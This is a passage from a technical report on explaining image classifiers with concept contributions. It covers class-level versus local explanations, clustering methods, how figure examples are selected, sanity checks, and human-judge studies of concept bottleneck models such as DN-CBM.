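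Such a concept acts much like the constant $b_k$, which raises or lowers a class's score by the same amount for every image. DN-CBM's heads have no constants, so training may well use widespread concepts in their place. If so, some concepts would appear in its class lists because they substitute for a constant.

Subtracting the concept's mean activation over the training set, $\bar c_j$, removes the part that all classes share:

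$$w_{kj}\,(\bar c_{kj} - \bar c_j)$$

For sky, this is 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0. Label-free CBM already does this subtraction when it standardizes activations. DN-CBM apparently does not, so its class lists can mix typical and distinctive concepts.

In an unbalanced dataset, the training mean partly reflects the class itself. If class $k$ makes up a share $s$ of the training images, and $\bar c_{\text{rest},j}$ is the mean activation over the others, then

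$$\bar c_{kj} - \bar c_j = (1 - s)\,(\bar c_{kj} - \bar c_{\text{rest},j})$$

For a class that makes up 80% of the images, the subtraction shrinks every difference to a fifth of what it would be if the class were compared with only the remaining images. The ranking within the class stays the same, but the lengths of its bars can no longer be compared with those of a rarer class.

Subtracting the training mean also leaves in place whatever a class shares with its close relatives, such as "citrus fruit" for oranges and lemons. To find out what separates the two, one can average the contrastive contributions over the photographs of oranges. For class $k$ and rival $l$, these averages are

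$$(w_{kj} - w_{lj})\,\bar c_{kj}$$

Suppose "citrus fruit" has weights of 0.8 for orange and 0.7 for lemon, and a mean standardized activation of 3 on oranges. On average, it then contributes 2.4 to the orange logit but only 0.3 to orange's lead over lemon. If "an orange color" has weights of 0.6 and −0.2 and a mean activation of 2, it contributes 1.2 to the logit and 1.6 to the lead. So "citrus fruit" comes first in the ordinary class list, but "an orange color" comes first in the contrastive one.

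### Which images to average

Rao and colleagues average over "images from that class in the validation set", which probably means images whose true label is the class. *CRAFT* instead uses the images that the model assigns to the class, because the aim is to understand the model and not how people labeled the data. Aysel and colleagues use only correctly classified images for their mean activations.

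The choice can change the result considerably. In another constructed example, a classifier correctly labels 70 of 100 photographs of junkyards. It also labels 20 photographs of farmyards as junkyards, mainly because they contain tractors.

| Photographs | Number | Mean contribution of corrosion | Mean contribution of tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkyards, labeled correctly | 70 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Junkyards, labeled as something else | 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
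| Farmyards, labeled "junkyard" | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Average by true label** | **100** | **1.90** | **0.24** |
| **Average by predicted label** | **90** | **2.17** | **0.68** |
| **Average over correct predictions** | **70** | **2.50** | **0.30** |

Grouping images by true label shows how the classifier scores real junkyards, including those it fails to recognize. If images are grouped by predicted label instead, the averages show which concepts contribute to a "junkyard" prediction, whether or not it is correct. Only this second grouping includes the farmyards misclassified as junkyards, and using it almost triples the average contribution of "tractor". *CRAFT* warns that restricting the analysis to correctly classified images can hide important biases and failures.

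This is a practical concern for DN-CBM on Places365. If its averages use true labels, they include many photographs that the classifier labelled as something else, nearly half of the total. The contributions of these photographs to the "cliff" or "junkyard" score are calculated correctly, but another class scored higher.

Grouping photographs by predicted label tends to produce higher averages. The classifier predicts a class when its logit is high, so this grouping selects photographs with large contributions to that class. It also requires no true labels, so it can be used on the images a classifier is given in deployment.

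### Showing the spread

An average can hide differences between images, and the simplest remedy is to also report how much the contributions vary. With a linear head, the standard deviation of a concept's contribution is the absolute value of its weight times the standard deviation of its activation over the class. In the class of ten photographs, this is 0 for the tractor, 0.8 for corrosion, 0.9 for the watermark and 1.0 for the car. The watermark's standard deviation is three times its mean, which suggests that a few images account for most of the average.

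The standard deviation also indicates how stable the ranking is. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the average over 50 images has a standard error of 0.9/√50, or about 0.13, so averages of 0.4 for the tractor and 0.3 for the watermark are too close to rank with confidence.

Quantiles are easier to interpret when a concept matters in only a few images. The watermark's median contribution is 0, but its highest is 3.0. In a larger class with the same proportions, the 75th percentile would be 0 and the 95th would be 3.0. If only one photograph in a hundred had a watermark, the 95th percentile would also be 0, and only the maximum would show the watermark's contribution. The image with the largest contribution is therefore worth looking at for each concept.

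Another useful figure is the share of images in which the top concept for the class is also the top concept in the local explanation. In the example it is 80%, so the top concept for the class is the wrong main reason for one image in five.

All of these figures describe the concepts one at a time. They show that corrosion is sometimes absent and that a watermark sometimes contributes a lot, but not that the watermark appears in a photograph without corrosion. Finding out which contributions occur together requires comparing whole explanations.

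### Grouping similar explanations

Suppose corrosion contributes 3.0 and the tractor contributes nothing in half the photographs of a class, and the reverse is true in the other half. Both concepts then average 1.5, which describes none of the photographs. The two halves are easy to describe separately, and clustering can find such groups when they aren't known in advance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), for heatmaps. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the classifier and divides it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score. SpRAy computes such a heatmap for every image of a class and then groups similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes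 this step as building a graph with one point per heatmap. The strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_l$ can come from a Gaussian function of their distance,

$$s_{il} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_l\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is close to 1 for nearly identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off.

The method then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links. If the heatmaps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of this gap suggests how many groups there are, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also mentions using the gap to rank classes for inspection. Finally, a person looks at the groups and decides what the heatmaps in each have in common. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based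 Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applied SpRAy to brain scans, averaged the heatmaps within each group. Averaging is less of a problem there because the heatmaps in each group are similar.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 images. Their classifier, an older type and not a deep network, recognized horses about as well as a modern network. They found that it used four strategies to label a picture "horse". One relied on the horse and its rider, and another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

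They confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also showed that a deep network recognized aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue strips that padded the photographs to a square. People had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

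The same clustering works with a list of concept contributions in place of each heatmap. In the class of ten photographs, number 9 is at least 3.6 away from every other, while each of the rest has a neighbor within 2, so a clustering method would probably separate number 9 from the others. Clustering contributions would also avoid splitting the source tag into two strategies, because a "source tag" concept is the same entry in the list whatever the shape of the photograph. But it can only reveal strategies that the concept list covers. A list written by a language model is unlikely to include padding, and the classifier's use of padding would then be attributed to other concepts.

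Clustering images by their concept activations shows which images the concept layer represents similarly. Rao and colleagues did this for all Places365 images with k-means, a standard clustering method, and looked at a random selection of the groups. One combined farming-related images and concepts from several classes. Clustering contributions instead groups images that have similar reasons for a label. With a linear head, this means multiplying each activation by the class weight before clustering, which removes concepts with zero weight and gives the most influence to those with large weights.

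#### Comparing a prediction with a prototype

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use clusters to judge new predictions. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations, works on ordinary networks and treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept. They compute the relevance of every concept for every training image of a class, which plays the role of a contribution. They then describe the class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

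$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal N(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\nu$ is the list of relevances for one image. Each Gaussian has a center $\mu_i^k$, called a prototype, and a matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ that describes how the relevances vary together around that center. The shares $\lambda_i^k$ add up to one. Each prototype is illustrated with the training image closest to it.

With a single Gaussian, the best-fitting center is the class average, and $\Sigma$ adds the spread around it. With several Gaussians, the class average is the average of the prototypes, weighted by their shares. In the class that is half corrosion and half tractors, a mixture of two Gaussians would recover the two groups.

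For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts contribute more or less to the prediction than they do in the prototype. In an example with a flamingo, the color red contributes less than usual. For photograph 9 in the constructed class, the difference from the class average is +2.7 for the watermark, −1.6 for corrosion, −1.0 for the car and 0 for the tractor. This connects the two kinds of explanation by presenting the local one as a departure from the class-level one.

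The prototypes revealed problems in ImageNet's training images. Some images were mislabeled, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". Others contained objects that served as shortcuts, such as tennis balls pictured with dogs and fences in front of white wolves. Dreyer and colleagues also found concepts for blur that helped the network recognize milk cans, because many photographs of them had low resolution.

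A prediction that matches a prototype is therefore typical of the model, but not necessarily sound. If enough junkyard photographs had watermarks, they would have their own prototype and photograph 9 would no longer stand out, so someone still has to inspect the prototypes.

The user must also choose the number of Gaussians, which are hard to fit when the concept layer is large. With DN-CBM's 8,192 concepts, a full matrix $\Sigma$ has about 33.6 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from the images of one class. The user would have to restrict the method to the concepts that matter for the class or ignore most of the relations between concepts.

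#### Clusters that also use the input

Two images can have similar explanations but look quite different. *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposes concept explanation clusters, which account for both explanation and appearance. The method computes a local explanation for each case, identifies the features that matter in it, and groups cases that are similar in both these features and the input data. It then describes each cluster by its combination of features, and the clusters together form the class-level explanation.

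The tests so far used text and tables, not images. In *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (Haedecke, 2026), the clusters for a class of texts could correspond to a particular product, with smaller clusters for aspects of that product. Some clusters contained unusual cases, and analyzing these and the misclassified cases helped identify weaknesses in the models. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on the thousands of activations in an image classifier's concept layer.

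### From a class-level concept back to one image

Clustering local explanations produces a class-level explanation. *CRAFT* presents a method that first finds the concepts of a class and then locates them in single images. Like TCAV, the method explains networks that have no concept layer.

The method takes the images that the network assigns to a class, cuts them into random crops, and records the network's features for each crop. It arranges these in a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

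$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ contains the amounts of the concepts in one crop. For a whole image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's features. If a concept is hard to interpret, the method can take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeat the procedure in an earlier layer, which splits it into more specific concepts.

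To measure importance, the method multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers, rebuilds the features and records how the output changes. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were held fixed. The index includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others, so it also suits networks in which concepts act jointly.

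With a linear head and independent random multipliers of equal variance, the index for one image depends only on the contributions:

$$S_j = \frac{(w_{kj} c_j)^2}{\sum_{m} (w_{km} c_m)^2}$$

For photograph 9, this gives 89% for the watermark, 10% for the car and 2% for the tractor. Squaring exaggerates the lead of the largest contribution and removes the sign, so readers cannot tell from the 10% that the car counts against the label.

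A heatmap for each concept links the explanation of a class to a single image. An ordinary heatmap marks the important region of a picture but doesn't show what the network detects there. In an example from *CRAFT*, a network wrongly finds a shovel in a photograph, and the ordinary heatmap doesn't explain the error. The paper's method calculates how the amount of each concept depends on the pixels and maps each concept separately. A reader can start with an important concept for the class "shovel" and see which part of the photograph triggered it.

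In DN-CBM and Label-free CBM, the class-level contributions are exactly the average of the local ones, but the bar charts don't show where in the picture a concept was found. With a map for each concept, a reader could check whether "corrosion" comes from the rusty cars in one photograph and from a brown hillside in another. The class average would combine the two into a single bar.

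## What a few chosen examples can and cannot show

Papers on concept contributions usually present their explanations in figures, with a few photographs next to their largest contributions or a few classes next to their highest averages. A reader could take such a figure as evidence for any of three claims:

1. The method can produce a convincing explanation.
2. Most of its explanations are as convincing as the ones in the figure.
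3. Its explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the classifier reached its decisions.

A single good example proves that the method can produce a convincing explanation. It is evidence about the method's other explanations only if someone chose it at random. Even a random example doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because readers compare the listed concepts with the photograph, not with the classifier's computation.

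The two junkyard photographs show that DN-CBM can list sensible concepts and that the list can change with the picture, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a paper shows eight randomly drawn explanations and all of them look right. If a fraction $f$ of the method's explanations look wrong, the chance of drawing eight good ones is $(1-f)^8$. This chance falls to 5% when

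$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

so the eight examples are still compatible with a failure rate of 31%, at the usual 95% confidence. For $n$ examples, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is large.

| Random examples, all convincing | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the eight looks wrong, the bound rises to 47%. Few papers have room for 59 bar charts, but an author can inspect 59 explanations, print eight of them and report how many of the 59 looked wrong.

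None of this applies when the author chooses the examples. Suppose only 30% of a method's explanations look right, and an author inspects 20 and publishes four good ones. The chance of finding at least four is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{20}{i}\, 0.3^i\, 0.7^{20-i} \approx 0.89$$

With a much better method, whose explanations look right 90% of the time, the author is almost certain to find four that look right. A figure showing four such examples would very probably appear with either method, so it hardly helps a reader tell them apart. Four random examples would help much more, because the chance that all four look right is 66% for the better method and 0.8% for the worse one, a ratio of 81 to 1.

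Chosen examples can mislead readers even if the author doesn't intend it. Most people choose examples that are easy to understand, which tends to exclude explanations full of odd concepts.

Random selection can also mislead if the author draws several sets of examples and keeps the best. If 70% of explanations look right, a random set of four will have all four look right 24% of the time. With three such sets to choose from, the chance that at least one looks entirely right rises to 56%. A rule that allows only one selection, such as taking the first image of every tenth class, avoids this problem.

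Reliance on examples has been common. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five included a study with users. (Among explainable AI papers of all kinds, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share with evidence from people at 0.7%.)

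### How published figures were selected

The figures in the DN-CBM paper differ in how Rao and colleagues chose their contents:

| Figures | Selection | Claim they can support |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with the images that activate them most | Concepts whose names fit well, then the strongest images | Some concepts are consistent and well named |
| Groups of images with similar activations | Random groups, random images | Most groups make sense, within the limits of a small sample |
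| Class-level explanations | Random images and the concepts with the highest averages, but no stated rule for the classes | Some classes have sensible lists |
| Local explanations | No stated rule for the photographs | Some predictions have sensible explanations |

The random images in the class-level figures only illustrate each class. Each concept list comes from all of the class's validation images, so the list for any one class has no sampling problem. But the paper shows only a few of the 365 classes, including "cliff", "harbor", "playroom" and "playground". Without a rule for choosing them, readers can't tell whether the other lists are as good.

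It is less clear how typical the local explanations are. In the main text, Rao and colleagues discuss those for a glacier, a swimming hole and the two junkyards. The paper gives no sign that these examples are unusually good, but it doesn't rule this out.

Rao and colleagues write that they add measurements of the concepts and their names so as not to rely only on "a few selected samples". For one of these measurements, people rated 15 SAE units, five drawn at random from each of the groups with the best-fitting, intermediate and worst-fitting names. This is a much better basis for a general claim than the figure with well-named concepts, but five units per group is a small sample. Even if all five had been flawless, up to 45% of that group could still be flawed.

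The paper does not measure how often its local and class-level explanations look right. Its description of the concepts as "intuitive and class-relevant" is based on visual inspection. The ratings can't show how often the explanations look right either, because a well-named concept can still have an unsuitable weight, and a few poorly named concepts could dominate many explanations.

Oikarinen and colleagues give readers somewhat more evidence. The main text of their Label-free CBM paper shows two correct decisions without saying how they were chosen. But the appendix adds explanations for four randomly chosen images from each of three datasets, with the image numbers, and weight diagrams for four random classes from each of two datasets. They judge the explanations to be of good quality. A reader who agreed about all four in one dataset could conclude that fewer than about 53% of that dataset's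 explanations look wrong. The two examples in the main text can't support even this weak conclusion.

A random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 350 random images for a study with paid raters, but only from images that all four compared models had classified correctly. This makes the comparison of explanations fair, but the results do not cover wrong predictions, where people may need explanations most.

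### When nobody knows the true contribution

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, had a further reason to rely on single images. Their method explains ordinary image classifiers, which have no concept layer. It trains a side network to predict CLIP's image features from the classifier's internal features, then scores each concept by comparing the prediction with CLIP's vector for the concept's name. Next, it finds the internal channels that most affect a concept's score and masks them one at a time. The more the class probability falls, the larger the concept's contribution.

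No dataset contains the true contributions for such a classifier. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore judge their computed contributions by eye, using one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, for which the concept "fish" has a large effect. They acknowledge that the lack of a quantitative measure makes validation difficult.

Another of their figures explains the prediction for a photograph of a jay mainly by "blue feather". They note that, for clarity, the figure includes only concepts that appear in the image. But a skeptical reader would look for contributions from concepts that aren't in the image, and this filter removes them.

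Their method also marks the region of the image where it finds each concept. They could measure how accurate these regions are because some datasets come with outlines of objects, parts, colors and materials. Their score is 0 for a region no better than random and 1 for an ideal one, and they count a region as correct if it scores above 0.5. On Broden, a collection of 63,305 images, the method's first choice of region for a ResNet-50 was correct about 15% of the time. When they took the best of its top four choices, the figure was 25%. Both figures were higher than those of the two competing methods. For ImageNet photographs, with the names of the pictured objects as concepts, 74% of the regions were correct.

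Every region in the jay figure is clear. A reader who took the jay as typical would have been roughly right about the main objects in ImageNet photographs but badly wrong about Broden. For the contributions, there is only the tench example and no measurement to check it against, so nobody can say how typical it is.

A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this difficulty because each contribution has a true value, the product of a known weight and a known activation. But a reader can't tell from the bar chart whether an activation measures the concept it is named after.

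### Why plausible and faithful come apart

A person who looks at an explanation sees a photograph, a label and a short list of concepts. They can check that the concepts appear in the photograph and suit the label, but a list can pass both checks without reflecting how the classifier works.

A language model asked for four things one would expect to see in a junkyard might return "rust", "old cars", "tires" and "scrap metal", which would suit most photographs of junkyards. The list doesn't draw on the classifier's weights or activations, so it can't explain why the classifier assigned the label. If 90% of such lists look right and 90% of faithful explanations do too, no number of examples that look right can distinguish the two, even if the examples are chosen at random. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often explanations look right.

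A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If a classifier relies on watermarks, a correct explanation may give "watermark" the longest bar for a photograph of a junkyard, and a reader may mistake the classifier's fault for a failure of the explanation. Nauta and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of visual inspection, because looking at an odd explanation can't settle whether the error is in the model or in the explanation method. They also report the objection that checking whether explanations look reasonable mostly tests the classifier's accuracy, since a classifier that has learned sensible rules will produce sensible-looking explanations.

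Choosing examples by their looks is therefore worse than uninformative, because the strange examples an author leaves out may be the most useful ones, those that reveal a shortcut.

The warning still applies to recent concept methods. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConceptSMILE* that concept explanations can be easy to read and still misrepresent a model. For example, a medical classifier may rely on an imaging artifact while the explanation names a real clinical sign. They recommend auditing explanations independently instead of accepting them because their concepts make sense.

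### Two older warnings

Researchers had run into both problems before concept bottleneck models became popular, first with heatmaps, also called saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether popular methods for making these maps depended on the classifier at all.

One test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the maps. Another shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This second network does no better than chance on new images, so it has learned nothing about what distinguishes the classes. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

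Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In an image labeled "bird", an edge detector traces the bird's outline, which looks like a good explanation of the label.

A third group of methods, including integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several layers, the shape of the bird was still visible in these maps. But the signs of the pixel values were scrambled, and the maps' rank correlation with the originals was close to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone comparing the maps by eye could miss how much the explanation had changed.

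This mixed result is relevant to concept contributions because, with a linear head, weight times activation is gradient times input, where the input is the concept layer. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input dominates how such products look, particularly when much of the input is zero. DN-CBM's activations are mostly zero, so only concepts that the SAE detects in a photograph can appear in its explanation.

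The constructed junkyard photograph has activations of 2 for "corrosion", 1 for "car" and 0 for "tractor". Its learned weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give the list "corrosion, car". Arbitrary weights of 0.4, 1.1 and −0.9 would give contributions of 0.8, 1.1 and 0, and therefore the list "car, corrosion". This list suits the photograph equally well, although the weights mean nothing. A concept list that matches the picture is thus evidence that the concept layer works, but very little evidence about the head. The problem should be milder in Label-free CBM, where activations are almost never exactly zero, so random weights could bring in concepts that don't belong.

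The randomization tests also have limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes passing them as a necessary condition, so a method that passes may still be wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the version that randomizes layers starting from the output. Researchers still use the tests. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies them to its own heatmaps.

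In the second case, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language model BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they tried to find out what single neurons represent by reading the sentences that activate each one most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking out or handing over objects. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the dataset.

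To see how general this was, they had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The patterns were real, since random sentences seldom had them, but they depended on the dataset. Each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a small part of possible sentences. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, as Rao and colleagues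 later did with their well-named concepts.

Even with several datasets, top-activating images show only the extreme end of a concept's range. The images that activate "corrosion" most strongly may all show rust, while weaker activations also come from brown hillsides. Most photographs that people want explained aren't among the top few, so their concept contributions usually come from weaker activations.

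### What examples are good for

Examples are still the easiest way to discover that something is wrong. A single clear failure, no matter how the author found it, disproves the claim that a method always works.

In one example from the DN-CBM appendix, the classifier mistook an indoor bus station for an airport terminal, and "plane" was among the top concepts although the photograph shows no plane. In another, it labeled a lagoon as a natural lake, mainly because of the concept "canoeing", although nobody in the picture is canoeing. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP or their own model learned to associate canoeing with lakes. Some correct predictions also had faulty explanations. "Districts" contributed to the prediction of a football field and "truth" to that of a brass memorial plaque, and Rao and colleagues consider both activations mistaken.

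Rao and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these cases, and doing so suggests that they didn't select only flattering examples. But the cases don't establish a failure rate. Rao and colleagues discuss seven correctly classified photographs in the appendix and call a concept incorrect in two of them. They state no rule for choosing the seven, so the true share could be well above or below two in seven.

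An example can also suggest a hypothesis to test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticizes the reliance on intuitions from individual examples but recommends using those intuitions as a starting point for clear, falsifiable hypotheses. The bus station suggests the hypothesis that "plane" responds to the interior of a terminal, whether or not a plane is visible. Someone could test this by collecting photographs of terminals without planes and counting how often the concept is active. If it is rarely active, the hypothesis is wrong.

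Kuroki and Yamasaki tested an explanation of a misclassified bird. Their classifier had labeled an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and the explanation gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When they masked the yellow regions, the classifier labeled the bird correctly. This is stronger evidence than a plausible bar chart, because the label could have stayed the same. However, the test used only one photograph, and masking a region removes its shape and texture along with its color.

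The best way to choose examples depends on how common the fault is. If a fault affects 5% of explanations, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, but a sample of eight has only a 34% chance. For rarer faults, a deliberate search is more efficient, for example among confident errors or the images where a concept contributes most. Deliberate selection is a problem only when a figure presents the results as typical.

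### What a caption should state

A short caption can tell readers which claim a figure supports. It should cover:

- **The images available for selection**, such as all validation images or only those the classifier got right.
- **The selection rule**, with the image numbers and, for a random draw, the seed and the number of draws.
- **The number of explanations inspected**, and how many of them looked wrong by a stated standard.
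- **Anything left out of the charts**, such as concepts that don't appear in the picture.

For class-level explanations, the caption should also state how the author chose the classes.

A caption for a random sample might read: "These eight photographs come from one random draw (seed 0) among all validation images that the classifier labeled 'junkyard'. Bars show the five largest contributions by absolute size, with no concepts removed. Of 59 explanations inspected, six included a concept that is not in the photograph." Six failures in 59 give an estimated failure rate of about 10%, and the reader can calculate the margin of error from these counts.

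If the author picked the examples by hand, a single sentence is enough: "We inspected 20 explanations and show the four clearest."

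## What studies with human judges have found

When a caption reports how many explanations looked wrong, the count still depends on the author's own judgment, so researchers can ask other people instead. In some studies, people rate whether a concept is coherent and well named, or choose the best of several explanations. In others, they classify cases with and without a model's help.

The task given to judges determines what a study can show about concept contributions. Ratings of a concept test whether its name fits its activation, but they don't involve weights. When judges choose between explanations, both weights and names affect what they see, but they pick the explanation that looks right, which may not be faithful. When judges use an explanation to make decisions, the results show whether it is useful.

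### Rating single concepts

Rao and colleagues had people rate 15 of DN-CBM's SAE units and, for comparison, nine raw CLIP features. Five of the SAE units came from the 2,000 with the best-fitting names, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the 2,000 with the worst-fitting names. They named the raw features from the same word list with another method, CLIP-Dissect, and drew three from each of the best-matched, middle and worst-matched groups. (They give the size of the middle group as 724, probably a slip for 524, since there are 1,024 features and the other groups have 250 each.)

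For each unit, participants saw its assigned word and twelve photographs, the four that activated the unit most in each of ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the photographs shared a recognizable concept and whether the word described it. In the examples shown at the start to explain the ratings, the photographs for "yellow" deserved high ratings on both questions, while those for "specified" had no clear common feature. Rao and colleagues ran the survey internally and received 22 responses.

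The sparse autoencoder (SAE) units were more consistent than the raw features, and poorly matched units scored lower in both sets. The scores appear only in plots. Some units had a clear common theme but an inaccurate name.

Mixing three datasets in each grid was a good choice because a unit that seems to mean one thing on ImageNet and another on Places365, as the BERT neurons did on different texts, would get a low rating. But participants saw the word while they judged the photographs, which may have helped them find a pattern they would otherwise have missed. The participants may also have been colleagues who knew what the method was for.

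The study also sampled the units in each group with equal probability, whether or not any class score depends on them. Judging explanations would require sampling units in proportion to their contributions and accounting for the number of concepts in each explanation. If 80% of the units had good names and each explanation used five at random, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of explanations would have no bad names.

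### Repeating DN-CBM

Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to replicate the main findings about DN-CBM. They conclude that the core ideas hold up, but less strongly than Rao and colleagues presented. Many active units appeared not to match their names, and Byrman and colleagues take this as a sign that DN-CBM's explanations lack faithfulness. In this report's terms, the problem is low concept accuracy.

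The replication by Byrman and colleagues used less data than the original, which could explain some of the shortfall. According to the notes to their code, about 68% of the web links in CC3M still worked in February 2025, and they used one in ten files from Places365 to save computation.

Byrman and colleagues also added a second stage to the SAE's training. It runs for another 30 passes through the data, with an added term that pushes each unit's dictionary vector towards the CLIP vector of its word. When the term's coefficient is 1.0, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors rises to about 1, so nearly every unit's vector points in the same direction as its word's. They found that a coefficient of 0.0001 worked best, with an average similarity of about 0.54.

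The added step shifts the directions found in CLIP's features towards the available words, so a unit with no suitable word may shift towards an unsuitable one. The higher similarity isn't evidence of better names, because training now optimises for it directly. Byrman and colleagues therefore tested the change in a user study. The new concepts were more interpretable, by a statistically significant margin, but the classifier was slightly less accurate.

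### Choosing between explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues had paid raters compare explanations from four models. The models differ in their concept names, the number of concepts they use and their weights, so raters could prefer one model's explanations just because its concept names are clearer.

A preference test could isolate the effect of the weights by comparing two explanations of the same photograph that use the same concepts. For the constructed junkyard photograph, raters would choose between "corrosion, car", the order given by the true weights, and "car, corrosion", the order given by arbitrary weights. If they chose the true order only half the time over many photographs, their approval of an explanation would not be evidence that its weights are right.

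### How many concepts people can use

People struggle to use a long list of concepts, even a faithful one. In the human studies for *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found that explanations with more than about 32 concepts were much less useful in practice. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* as a reason to build models with only six concepts.

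Whether DN-CBM can stay under such a limit depends on how one counts concepts. Rao and colleagues counted the concepts needed to reach 90% of an image's logit, and report that some versions of the classifier need very few, with only a small loss of accuracy. De Santis and colleagues counted up to 95% of the total absolute contribution, and found a large loss of accuracy at an average of five concepts.

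The first count is lower when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose an image has contributions of 3, 2, −1 and −1, which add up to a logit of 3. The largest contribution alone reaches 90% of the logit. But the absolute contributions add up to 7, and all four are needed to reach 95% of that. A reader who saw only the first concept would not learn that two others counted against the label.

### Deciding with a model's help

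Earlier user studies, as Bogani and colleagues summarize them, suggest that people find concept explanations informative and easy to interpret, but few of these studies measured whether the explanations made people more accurate. Bogani and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with a total of 705 participants and 6,959 classifications. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows.

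The two tasks differ in how familiar the classes are and how objective the concepts are, which should matter. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, though they may disagree about whether one shows "time pressure" or an "operational tone". Few people can tell the sparrows apart, but anyone can look for a "striped chest" or a "white throat".

Each participant classified ten items without being told whether the answers were right. The model was right about eight of the ten, so someone who always followed it would score 80%. Bogani and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four levels of support:

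- **No support**: the participant saw only the item.
- **Label only**: the model's label appeared as well.
- **Fixed concepts**: six boxes also showed which concepts the model had detected.
- **Changeable concepts**: the participant could also switch any concept on or off and see the updated label.

| Support | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
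| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(Bogani and colleagues report the 60%. The approximate figures follow from the other two bird columns, and rounding makes them uncertain by about five points.)

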